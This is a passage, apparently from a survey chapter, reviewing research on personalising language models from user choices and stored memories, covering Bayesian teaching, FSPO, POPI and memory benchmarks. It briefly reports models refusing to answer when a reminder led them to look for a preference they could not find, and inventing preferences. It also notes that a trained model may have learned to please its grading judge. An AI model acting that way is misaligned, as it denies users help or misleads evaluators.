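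Qiu and colleagues tried simple remedies for Gemma 2 9B, but asking it to reason step by step raised its final accuracy only to 39 per cent, and giving it 30 rounds instead of five left it at 37 per cent. The base model scored 36 per cent, so post-training does not seem to have caused the low accuracy.

Two further tests by Qiu and colleagues suggest that Gemma has difficulty applying a user's preferences, even when the prompt describes them. In the first, they asked Gemma to rate the user's preference on each feature from 1 to 5, then used ordinary code to calculate a recommendation from those ratings. The calculated recommendations were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the model's own. In the second, they added a written description of the ideal assistant's estimate of the user's preferences to the prompt. Gemma's own recommendations were then right 38 per cent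 of the time, while those calculated from its ratings were right 62 per cent of the time. A developer working with a small model could ask it to estimate the user's preferences and use a program to calculate the recommendation, at least where the options have features that a program can compare.

### Training on an ideal assistant's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained each of the three smallest models once for all users. They generated ten conversations for each of the 624 users and trained the models to reproduce the assistant's side. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user was about to choose. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended the ideal assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

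| Model | Trained on right answers: one choice | Five choices | Trained on ideal guesses: one choice | Five choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 61% | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 62% | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 53% | 55% | 68% |

The models learned more from the ideal assistant's guesses than from the right answers, probably because the prompt in an early round contains too little information to determine the right answer. For example, a user who chose flight B above might weigh price and duration in many different ways. Training on right answers therefore rewards the model for recommendations that the evidence does not support, whereas the ideal assistant's guess always follows from the choices in the prompt.

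Qiu and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that mistakes in the training data help only by stopping the model from memorising it. They trained Gemma on right answers with 40 per cent replaced by random wrong ones, which is about the ideal assistant's average error rate, and Gemma reached only 45 per cent. The ideal assistant's starting assumptions mattered less. Gemma still reached 66 per cent when trained on an ideal assistant whose starting assumptions were the opposite of its own, such as expecting users to want expensive flights if Gemma expected them to want cheap ones.

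The test used new flights but the same 624 kinds of user as the training, so it did not measure whether the models can handle unfamiliar preferences. Tests on other products provide better evidence of this. Training on flights alone raised Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels after five choices from 37 to 66 per cent. On a shopping task with descriptions of real products, its accuracy rose from 54 to 73 per cent, while a model trained directly on that task reached 84 per cent.

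Li and colleagues, whose film recommender also imitated a Bayesian teacher, found no such transfer between films and puzzles. The tasks probably explain the difference. Flights, hotels and products all require the model to compare a few listed options and learn from the user's choice, whereas recommending films and solving puzzles require different questions and different reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who rated how much they cared about each feature of a flight and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. Every model was less accurate for them than for the simulated users, because people's choices did not always match the preferences they had just stated. The untrained models started well and did not improve. Many people want cheap flights, so a model that assumes this does well without learning anything about the individual. The trained models improved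 with each choice, and those trained on the ideal assistant's guesses did better than the ideal assistant.

A model trained to imitate the ideal assistant can outperform it here because the ideal assistant is built for users who never err, so one careless choice makes it permanently rule out the user's true weights. A person who errs one time in ten has only a 59 per cent chance of making five choices without an error. Gemma, trained on the ideal assistant's guesses, was also more accurate than that assistant when simulated users chose wrongly between 10 and 60 per cent of the time. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for errors, like the calculation for the new user above, would not have this fault, but Qiu and colleagues did not compare the models with one.

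### The recommendation, the probabilities and the beliefs behind them

A model can recommend the right flight by chance, even when its estimate of the user is wrong or when it fails to use a good one. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same trained models at three levels: the recommended flight, the probabilities the model gives to all three flights, and its beliefs, meaning its estimate of the user's weights.

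The first two are visible in the model's output. To look for the beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from the numbers inside the network. If a probe can predict the ideal assistant's estimate of the user's weights, the network contains that information, though it may not use it. To test whether the network uses it, they averaged the internal states from the 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as low prices, and blended this average into the model's state during another conversation. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal assistant's would change under the new belief.

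The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Measure | Trained on ideal guesses | Trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matches the ideal assistant's | 84% | 69% |
| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and the ideal assistant's | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| A program's recommendation from the model's beliefs matches the ideal assistant's | 86% | 78% |
| Recommendation responds correctly to an inserted belief | 77% | 52% |

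For the model trained on right answers, a program that made recommendations from the model's estimate of the user's preferences agreed with the ideal assistant 9 percentage points more often than the model did. The model therefore had information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect. For the model trained on ideal guesses, the difference was only 2 points, so most of its remaining errors came from the estimate itself. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the other model.

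The last row shows accuracy with equal weight on cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same. The model trained on right answers scored 52 per cent, which is close to chance. Inserting beliefs from the model trained on ideal guesses raised its score to 61 per cent, still well short of the other model's 77. Training on ideal guesses therefore improved both the estimate of the user's preferences and the use of that estimate.

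The order of the choices did not significantly affect either trained model. Tsvilodub and colleagues then restricted which parts of the prompt the better model could draw on. Its accuracy fell to 68 per cent when it could still combine all the choices at the end, and to 56 per cent when it had to pass an estimate from round to round. This suggests that the model combines all the evidence when it needs an answer rather than keeping a running estimate, although both restrictions reduced its accuracy considerably.

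### Learning from many users how to interpret a few choices

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) trains a model directly on users' choices. It doesn't need a fixed list of features or an ideal assistant whose guesses the model can imitate, neither of which exists for a task like explaining compound interest. FSPO borrows from meta-learning, in which a system practises on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly, and treats each user as one task.

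The training data consist of preference pairs labelled with the identity of the user who made each choice. Training repeats four steps:

1. It picks a user and draws a few of that user's pairs to serve as examples.
2. It draws another pair from the same user and keeps its label out of the prompt.
3. It builds a prompt from the examples and the question in the held-out pair.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that, given this prompt, the answer the user chose becomes more likely relative to the answer the user rejected.

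Another user may have chosen the opposite answer to the same question, so the model can predict both choices only by using each user's examples. This distinguishes FSPO from ordinary RLHF on pooled data. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new user only has to supply a few pairs for the prompt.

The fourth step relies on the reweighting formula from RLHF. Solving that formula for the reward shows that a change in a response's probability implies a reward:

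implied reward of y = (1/β) × log( P(y given the question and examples) / reference P(y given the question) ) + a constant

The constant cancels when we compare two answers. Suppose the new user's examples make the trained model twice as likely as the reference model to write a brief answer and half as likely to write a long one. With β = 1, the gap in implied reward is log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model in effect predicts an 80 per cent chance that the user would pick the brief answer. The FSPO model therefore both writes answers and acts as a reward model that gets its information about the user from the prompt.

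In the version that worked best, the loss for one held-out pair is

loss = (h − β/2)²

where h is the log of the probability ratio for the chosen answer minus the log of the ratio for the rejected one. (Singh and colleagues write 1/β for what is β here.) This objective, called IPO, penalises h for being too large as well as too small, so a single label can't push the probabilities to extremes. With β = 1, the target for h is 0.5, and the loss would pull the pair in the example back from 1.39.

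### The users FSPO learned from

Singh and colleagues needed many users who each made many choices, so they used language models to simulate them. Roleplay, the broadest of their three tests, has 1,500 invented people who differ in age, gender and location and ask about everyday matters such as cooking or retirement. The other two tests cover reviews of films and books, and explanations for readers with different levels of education.

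When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers are nearly alike, so a choice between them reveals little about a user's preferences. To vary the answers in their data, Singh and colleagues had the model list different viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. They also used several models. Together, these steps lowered the average similarity between answers from 0.94 to 0.71, where 1 means identical.

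The other problem was inconsistent labels. If a description does not mention diet, the labelling model might choose a vegan recipe for that person in one pair and a steakhouse in another. For such cases, the researchers had a model pick an answer at random and add a detail to the description that would justify the same choice in future. This lowered the average uncertainty of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is about the difference between a 66–34 split and a 97–3 split. The simulated users are therefore far more predictable than the new user in the running example, who picks what she prefers 80 per cent of the time.

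The data also support a variant called user description rationalization (RAT), in which the model first writes a description of the user from the pairs, then answers the question using both the pairs and the description. Singh and colleagues trained the model to write these descriptions by comparing two at a time and rewarding the one closer to the true description. Training requires true descriptions, but a new user only has to provide choices. RAT resembles the remedy in Li and colleagues' film task, where a model recommended the best film far more often when it wrote out its estimates.

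Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on Roleplay users and questions that were not in the training data. A judge model, given the user's true description, compared each method's answer with one from the untrained model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Win rate over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| The user's pairs in the prompt, no training (few-shot prompting) | 63.2% |
| Imitating chosen answers, with the user's pairs in the prompt | 62.8% |
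| IPO without the user's pairs | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description (RAT) | 90.3% |
| Untrained model given the true description | 90.9% |

Training on pooled preferences alone produced a win rate of 72.4 per cent, higher than that of the untrained model with the user's pairs in its prompt. Much of FSPO's advantage over the untrained model therefore comes from writing answers that people in general prefer. The gap between 72.4 and 82.6 per cent is a better measure of what the individual's examples contributed. RAT came within a point of the result with the true description. It could have done this without identifying each of the 1,500 people, because it only needed the parts of a description that affected the answers to the test questions.

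All the Roleplay users are synthetic, so Singh and colleagues also ran a study with 50 real participants. Each participant labelled preference pairs, which became the examples in the prompt, and then compared two answers to each of 11 new questions. One answer came from FSPO and the other from a baseline, shown in random order. Participants preferred FSPO's answer in 68.2 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model and 72.3 per cent of those with a model fine-tuned on answers from varied viewpoints.

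The result is encouraging because FSPO learned only from synthetic users. But the participants did not compare FSPO's answers with those of the pooled IPO model, which had beaten the untrained model by a wide margin on synthetic users, or with answers that FSPO wrote from someone else's examples. Either comparison would have shown how much of the 68.2 per cent came from fitting the individual rather than from better answers overall.

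### Replacing the examples with a summary

Preference pairs take up a lot of space in the prompt because they contain full answers. In the tests in *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four to eight pairs added about 3,000 tokens to every request. POPI uses one language model to turn a user's pairs into a short written summary, and another to write answers using that summary. All users share the same two models.

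A summary written by an off-the-shelf language model may include details that make no difference to later answers, so Chen and colleagues trained the summariser by reinforcement learning. For each training user, the summariser writes eight candidate summaries. The training procedure puts each one into the answering model's prompt and measures how well that model separates the answers the user chose from those the user rejected. Summaries that do better than the average of the eight become more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original summariser keeps the text readable. An optional second stage trains the answering model to use the summaries.

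Chen and colleagues show that the training loss has three parts:

loss = error of the answering model + constant − information the summary gives about the choice, beyond the question

The last term is the expected information gain used earlier to compare questions. A summary written from the pairs can't contain more information about the user's choices than the pairs themselves. If it leads to better answers, it must be because the answering model can use it more easily, or because the summariser learned from other users how to interpret such choices.

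Chen and colleagues used the same small model and the same three kinds of test as Singh and colleagues. The table shows win rates over the untrained model given no information about the user. The margins of error are 3 to 5.5 points.

| What the prompt contains | Explanations | Reviews | Roleplay | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pairs | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% | 3,021–3,175 |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% | 529–536 |
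| Summary from POPI | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 53–321 |
| Raw pairs, answering model also trained | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% | 3,021–3,175 |
| Summary from POPI, answering model also trained | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% | 53–321 |

The trained summaries did better than raw pairs in every test where the answering model stayed fixed. Training shortened the summaries for explanations from about 540 tokens to 53, although it has no explicit penalty for length. Brevity alone did not produce the gain, since the untrained summariser's win rate was still 47.5 per cent when Chen and colleagues told it to keep to a similar length.

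Chen and colleagues' figures for raw pairs contradict those in *FSPO*. On Roleplay, Singh and colleagues found that putting raw pairs in the prompt raised the win rate to 63.2 per cent, and that training with them raised it to 82.6. For what should be similar methods, Chen and colleagues report 35.3 and 38.7, both lower than the win rate when the model ignores the user. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Chen and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples and used DPO, another preference objective, with their own prompt template. Singh and colleagues generated over a million preferences and discarded judgments that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. DPO alone is an unlikely cause, since FSPO reached 81.3 per cent with it. Nobody has tested the other explanations, so it is unclear how much a developer should expect from raw examples with a model of this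 size.

Larger models use raw example pairs better than smaller ones do. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight other models without further training. On explanations, the win rate averaged 70.8 per cent with the summaries and 63.1 with raw pairs. Much of this difference came from the smallest model, with one billion parameters, which scored 62.7 per cent with the summaries and 27.2 with raw pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet did equally well with both, within the margin of error (70.2 with the summaries and 72.4 with raw pairs), and DeepSeek-R1 did better with raw pairs (79.4 against 70.9). Neither worked well on Roleplay, where the summaries averaged 52.6 per cent across the eight models and raw pairs 43.0.

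### Using the examples to score answers

The examples can also help a system choose among answers it has already written. A reward model takes the user's example pairs, a new question and a candidate answer, and scores the answer for that user. Like FSPO, it is trained across many users and then keeps its weights fixed. It can score another model's answers, so the model that writes them needs neither the examples nor further training.

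Results in *POPI* suggest that examples may help a model recognise the answers a user would like more than they help it write them. Besides win rates, Chen and colleagues measured how often a method's implied reward favoured the answer the user had chosen, where 50 per cent is chance. On Roleplay, the model trained with raw pairs was right 65.3 per cent of the time, but its own answers won only 38.7 per cent of comparisons. The two measures usually agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.80 across all methods and tests.

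However, 65 per cent accuracy is low for a scorer, and the test pairs came from other models. A scorer may do worse on several answers from one model, because they differ less. Scoring also takes more computation as the number of candidates grows. With 3,000 tokens of examples, scoring 16 answers means processing 48,000 tokens of examples, unless the system processes them once and reuses the result. That much computation is hard to justify for a user who has supplied only three or four choices, unless the answer matters a great deal.

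### When each form is worth its cost

Raw pairs need no preparation, which suits a single session with a capable model. They also keep details that a summary might drop. If a suitable summariser already exists, using a summary soon reduces the total number of tokens processed. On Roleplay, the system processes about 3,000 tokens once to write a 200-token summary, then saves about 2,800 tokens on each later question, so its total is lower than with raw pairs by the second question.

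Training the summariser takes more compute. In POPI, the summariser wrote 160,000 summaries for each of these tests, eight for each of 20,000 training samples. This training makes sense for a provider with many users and a small answering model. With a strong model, the evidence on explanations favours raw pairs or shows no clear difference, so the main reason to summarise is to save tokens. The user can also read a summary and correct a mistake, which is difficult with three pairs of long answers.

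FSPO and Bayesian teaching require access to the model's weights, and training data from many real or simulated users. They improve a model that interprets examples badly much more than changing the prompt did. The trained models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether either method would help a current large model as much. All these methods assume that the user's preferences stay the same from one question to the next. Chen and colleagues wrote a new summary for each question, but this raised the average win rate on explanations only from 70.8 to 72.1 per cent.

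### How wrong generalisation shows

A model can draw the wrong conclusion from examples and still give fluent, confident answers. In the flight task, one symptom is that accuracy stays flat as the user makes more choices, because the model is answering from its assumptions about people in general. Such a model does worst for unusual users. Untrained Gemma's final accuracy fell by about 10 points for each unit of distance between the user's weights and the model's initial assumptions, where distances ranged from 0 to about 2. After training on ideal guesses, Gemma's final accuracy no longer fell with distance.

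Another symptom is that answers get worse when the examples are present, as the win rates below 50 per cent on Roleplay show. The pairs covered unrelated topics, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they disturbed the answers more than they guided them. For the new user, this would be an explanation of mortgages that keeps returning to inflation and bonds because her examples covered them.

The model may also pick up the wrong feature. From her first two choices, it could conclude that she wants only brevity, and leave out the worked example. Or it could conclude that she wants examples and doesn't care about length, and write six paragraphs with a calculation in each. A written description makes such mistakes easier to find, as long as the model bases its answer on it. Qiu and colleagues found that what Qwen 2.5 7B said about a user's preferences was a poor guide to what it would recommend.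 Training on ideal guesses raised the accuracy of its recommendations to 68 per cent, but the preferences it stated when asked led to the right flight only 36 per cent of the time.

A developer can also hide one of a user's choices at a time and check whether the model predicts it from the others. With eight choices, this test is weak. If a user picks the option they prefer 80 per cent of the time, a model that always predicted the preferred option would have an 80 per cent chance of getting at least six of the eight right, and a model that picked at random would have a 14 per cent chance. The test becomes useful when the developer runs it across many users. It can then reveal that a method doesn't use the examples, though it can't show which users' preferences the model has got wrong.

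## Storing, retrieving and using what the user has said before

The new user's choices help only while they are in the prompt. Suppose she also wrote "Keep it short and show me the sum" in that first conversation. Two weeks later she starts a new conversation and asks how a mortgage works. The model's weights have not changed, and the new prompt contains only her question. She gets six paragraphs again unless another part of the system saved her remark and puts it back in the prompt.

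### From a remark to a line in the prompt

A typical memory system handles her remark in five steps:

1. It reads the finished conversation and extracts what may matter later, such as "prefers short explanations that include a calculation".
2. It stores this line with a date and usually an embedding, which lets a computer compare texts by meaning.
3. It updates the store. If an older line covers the same subject, the system can replace it, merge the two or keep both.
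4. It searches the store when she asks about mortgages and retrieves the few entries closest to her question.
5. It places those entries in the prompt with her question, and the model answers.

The fourth step can fail for preferences about style. When the user asks about mortgages, a search by meaning may return an old conversation about house prices but miss a stored preference for short explanations, because that preference has little in common with the question. A system can avoid this by including a brief user profile in every prompt, without searching. This suits preferences that apply to most answers, but a profile containing everything the user has mentioned would be long and mostly irrelevant to any one question.

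### Five ways to keep a history

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) compares 16 systems that cover the main designs. The simplest puts the whole history in the prompt. This omits nothing, but the model has to find one relevant sentence among tens of thousands of tokens and process all of them to answer each question.

Passage retrieval stores the raw conversations and adds only the best matches to the prompt, ten in these tests. BM25, an old and widely used ranking formula, scores passages by the words they share with the question. Embedding search can also match related terms, such as "hay fever" and "pollen". With either method, the model receives the user's own words and still has to recognise a preference inside a passage that may be about something else.

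Mem0, an open-source system, uses a language model to extract short, separate facts from each conversation as it arrives. It later retrieves these facts instead of passages from the conversation, which makes the prompt much shorter. The risk is that the facts are selected before the user's later questions are known, so details needed to answer those questions may not be stored.

A knowledge graph stores entities and the relations between them, such as a link labelled "allergic to" from the user to pollen. Zep records when each relation became true and when it entered the system. HippoRAG-v2 follows links from the entities in a question, so it can reach an entry that shares no words with the question.

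The model can manage the memory itself. Letta, also known as MemGPT, gives the model functions for moving information between a small core memory that is always in the prompt, a searchable log of conversations, and an archive. A-MEM writes linked notes and revises old ones as new information comes in. In Self-RAG, the model decides whether to search, then checks whether the results are relevant.

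OpenAI and Anthropic offer memory features in ChatGPT and Claude, but Feng and colleagues tested neither product. Their results for Claude come from the underlying model with the whole history in its prompt.

### How soon a model stops following a stated preference

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, an early benchmark for the first of these designs. It contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, with each question chosen so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference. In one pair, the user dislikes jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Up to 100,000 tokens of real conversations on other subjects separate the preference from the question.

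When users stated the preference in a single sentence, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to below 30 within five turns. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most models were below 10 per cent. A prompt of that length is short for all of these models, so length can't have been what limited them. The next table, which covers only questions about restaurants, shows the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt that reminds the model to consider the user's preferences.

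| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini's score from 7 to 91 per cent. The model could evidently find and follow the preference but rarely did so without the reminder. At 300 turns the reminder helped only o1-preview, which suggests that the other two models could no longer find the preference. Reminders and similar prompts also led some models to invent preferences, or to refuse to answer because they could not find one.

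Zhao and colleagues also tested whether several preferences interfere with each other. They spread preferences on unrelated topics through the conversation and asked about the first one. The model followed the first preference more often as the number of preferences grew. They guess that a series of stated preferences leads the model to treat all of them as constraints on its answers. The result comes from one older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with the reminder in its prompt, but it gives some reason to think that a profile can hold several preferences without making the model less likely to follow each one.

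Newer models have the same difficulty, although not to the same degree. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on RealPref, a benchmark with 100 invented users and histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Each preference appears in one of four forms, from a direct statement to a series of experiences that the model must combine across several conversations to infer the preference. A judge model graded the answers for awareness of the preference, agreement with it, and general quality.

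Scores fell as histories grew longer and as the preferences became less explicit. They fell most steeply for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, probably because the other models rarely used preferences in free-form answers even with short histories and explicit preferences. Scores also fell when the user's hints were further from the end of the history. In two histories of 142,000 tokens, scores were lower when most of the irrelevant conversation came after the hints than when it was scattered among them. A reminder worked about as well as retrieval for histories short enough for the model to handle, but retrieval worked better for longer ones.

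RealPref also includes preferences that users never express but that follow from ones they do. For example, a user who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. All the models did worse on these unexpressed preferences. Even with a reminder, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored lower on them than on expressed preferences without a reminder. How much this matters is debatable, because the benchmark counts the inference as correct, but a real person might care only about cosmetics. Guo and colleagues ran each test once.

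### Testing recall and behaviour on the same preference

If a model recommends a jazz club to someone who dislikes jazz, neither benchmark can reliably show whether the model could still have stated that preference. Feng and colleagues therefore ran two tests on each of 1,000 preferences. They took 50 invented people and their preferences from the dataset *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and gave each person a history of about 80 conversations, or roughly 30,000 tokens. Some systems read the whole history at once, and the others received the conversations one at a time.

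Each preference has three versions. For a pollen allergy, the user says in the explicit version that she gets hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, she asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a plan to meet indoors instead of in the park. In the inferential version, the whole conversation is about the allergy, though again she never names it. She describes watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that will not make her sleepy.

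The recall test is a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The behaviour test, in a separate session, is a request that the allergy should affect but that doesn't mention it, such as one for a place and packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 judges both. An answer passes the behaviour test if it takes the allergy into account in a way that the same model's answer without any memory does not. Models with no history passed the recall test less than 3 per cent of the time, so guessing explains very little of the recall scores.

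The utilisation rate combines the two tests:

utilisation rate = preferences both recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

Mem0 recalled 977 of the 1,000 explicit preferences and acted on 704 of those (72 per cent). It recalled 309 incidental preferences and acted on 141 (46 per cent), and it recalled 523 inferential preferences and acted on 242 (also 46 per cent). Feng and colleagues average the three rates with equal weight, which gives 54.6 per cent. Counting every recalled preference equally would raise the figure to 60 per cent, because most of the recalled preferences were explicit.

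The table shows ten of the 16 systems. All those in the lower part use GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. The approximate averages for Claude and Letta are calculated from the paper's results for separate types of preference.

| System | Recall, explicit | Recall, incidental | Recall, inferential | Average utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | about 65% |
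| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| BM25 (passages, by shared words) | 86.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 17.2% |
| Embedding search (passages, by meaning) | 97.6% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 31.8% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| Zep (knowledge graph) | 52.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 16.7% |
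| Letta (model-managed) | 89.5% | 14.3% | 22.1% | about 26% |
| Self-RAG (model-managed) | 94.2% | 25.0% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

Recall dropped sharply in every system when the preference was only a side detail. Even Gemini, the best at this, recalled little more than half of these incidental preferences. Most systems did better on inferential preferences, even though no sentence states them, and Feng and colleagues attribute this to the conversation staying on the subject.

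The conversations may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote the inferential ones following an instruction that a perceptive reader should be able to work out the preference in one step. The incidental ones came from the older dataset, which did not have that rule. In the paper's excerpt for one user with a pollen allergy, he says only that he lingers in the house and takes out his pipe in the cooler evening hours. That excerpt alone is not enough to infer the allergy, so some of the preferences that systems failed to recall may never have been recoverable.

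Adding Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini raised the average utilisation rate from 16.3 to 54.6 per cent, close to Gemini's. Most of the improvement came from acting on preferences the model could already recall. With the whole history in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini recalled 84 per cent of explicit preferences but acted on only about a fifth of those. With Mem0, it recalled 98 per cent and acted on 72 per cent of those. A few short facts seem to be much easier for a weak model to apply than 30,000 tokens of conversation, which fits the results for trained summaries of preference pairs.

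However, structure alone did not help, as Zep lost almost half of the explicit preferences. The study tested only one implementation of each system, with one small model, so it can't show whether knowledge graphs in general are poorly suited to this purpose or only Zep's is.

Feng and colleagues link the lead of Claude and Gemini partly to their million-token context windows. But a 30,000-token history also fits into the 128,000-token windows of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the difference probably comes from how the models use the text.

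The best system acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled on average, but the rate varied widely. Claude acted on 75 to 88 per cent of the explicit preferences it recalled, depending on the type. It recalled about half of the incidental preferences and acted on about half of those, so it used only about a quarter of them overall.

The behaviour test is also somewhat too easy to pass. Mem0 passed it for 270 incidental preferences, including 129 that it had failed to recall. Zep recalled 2.3 per cent of incidental preferences but passed the behaviour test for 10.8 per cent. The systems may have retrieved some of these preferences for the behaviour test but not for the recall test. Even so, a system with almost no useful memory seems to pass about one time in ten, so the true utilisation rates are probably a little lower than reported.

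An unused preference can do the most harm when it concerns health. In Feng and colleagues' opening example, a user whose email mentions a peanut allergy is later recommended pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. Averaged over the systems, health preferences had the lowest utilisation rate. GPT-4o-mini acted on 5 per cent of the health preferences it recalled, GPT-4o on 15.5 per cent and Mem0 on 44.8 per cent. Feng and colleagues suggest that connecting an allergy to a picnic takes more knowledge than connecting a favourite cuisine to a restaurant.

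The stronger models do not fit this pattern. Claude's rate for health was 71.3 per cent, the highest of its five categories, and Gemini's was 61.8 per cent, above its average. Their weakness was in recall. Claude recalled only 21.6 per cent of health preferences mentioned incidentally, compared with 49 per cent of all incidental preferences. A weak model might repeat a user's peanut allergy back to her and still suggest a dish containing peanuts, while the greater risk with a strong model is that it misses an allergy she mentions in passing.

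### Where Mem0 lost the preference

To find out why Mem0 recalled preferences without acting on them, Feng and colleagues reran the behaviour test on all 722 such cases, first with the original conversation in the prompt. If the answer was still wrong, they stated the preference directly in the prompt, as in "This user has a pollen allergy."

| How the user expressed the preference | Cases | Fixed by the conversation | Fixed only by the plain statement | Not fixed |
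|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 273 | 133 | 95 | 45 |
| Incidental | 168 | 19 | 117 | 32 |
| Inferential | 281 | 70 | 171 | 40 |
| All | 722 | 222 | 383 | 117 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the cases in the third column to retrieval, those in the fourth to comprehension, and the rest to a failure to apply information the model had been given. Retrieval was the most common problem for explicit preferences, even though Mem0 had retrieved the same preferences for the recall test. The direct question about allergies resembles the stored fact much more closely than the request for a picnic spot does. So a developer who tests a memory system with direct questions will overestimate how often it helps.

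The paper describes the last column as a ceiling set by the language model, and that ceiling is fairly high. If every prompt had included a plain statement of the preference, and this had not spoiled any answer that was already right, only 45 of the 977 recalled explicit preferences would have gone unused, and the utilisation rate would have been 95 per cent instead of 72. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, can usually act on a fact stated in its prompt. But the experimenters knew which fact each request needed, and a deployed system has to work that out.

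### Training a model to keep its own notes

Most of the systems above use an off-the-shelf model to decide what to save, but Jiang and colleagues trained one to do this. Their dataset has 1,000 invented people with more than 20,000 preferences, most of which they reveal in passing while asking for something else, such as a translation. When GPT-5-Chat was given the history directly, it chose the answer that suited the user from four options 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

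Jiang and colleagues found that shortening the histories from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens did not significantly improve the results of the OpenAI models they tested. They conclude that the difficulty is interpreting the hints, not finding them. RealPref did find that results declined as histories grew longer over a similar range. Padding may explain the difference, because the longer histories in PersonaMem-v2 contain extra conversations about code and mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from personal ones, while RealPref's padding includes small talk.

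The training used Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The model reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and, after each chunk, rewrites a memory of at most 2,048 tokens. It then answers the question from the memory alone:

new memory = model(next chunk, old memory)  
answer = model(final memory, question)

The model writes the memory before it sees the question, so it has to keep whatever is likely to matter. Training runs the whole process eight times for each question. If a run's final answer suits the user, the run receives a reward, which also applies to every memory update in that run. The model thus learns to keep the details that prove useful for answering.

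| System | Choosing among four answers | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, memory only | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The memory is one-sixteenth the length of the 32,000-token history it replaces. Writing it takes eight updates, which require reading the history once and the growing memory each time, up to about 48,000 tokens in all. From the second question onwards, the total number of tokens read, including those updates, is lower than with the full history. The memory is ordinary prose, and one example records that the user likes spring outings but avoids grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy.

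The four-billion-parameter model's win over GPT-5-Chat is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small model was trained on 18,000 questions from the generator that produced the test questions, though about different people, and GPT-5-Chat was not. GPT-5-Chat also graded the written answers both in training and in the test, so the small model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge rates highly. The multiple-choice scores do not depend on a judge, but Guo and colleagues found that models may pick the right option because it stands out from the other three. The comparison between the two trained models is more informative, since both had the same training. It suggests that a compact memory loses nothing important at this length.

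### When a preference changes

Suppose the new user enrols on a finance course and asks the assistant to show every step. She may no longer want short answers, or she may still want them outside the course and, after the exam, for finance too. A store that overwrites the old preference can't restore it later, while one that keeps both preferences leaves the model to choose between them, with their dates as the main clue.

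Zhao and colleagues tested a simple case where the user states one preference and later a conflicting one, and the model should follow the later one. Models did so most often when the conflicting preference came first, less often when an unrelated preference did, and least often when the later preference stood alone. A contradiction may draw the model's attention to the subject. But the correct preference always came last, so a model that always follows the latest statement would do well on this test and fail with the user whose course ends.

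The Know–Act results do not cover changes in preferences. For 81.7 per cent of the preferences tested, the original data included a later conversation in which the user revised the preference or asked the assistant to forget it. Feng and colleagues removed these conversations to keep the right answer unambiguous.

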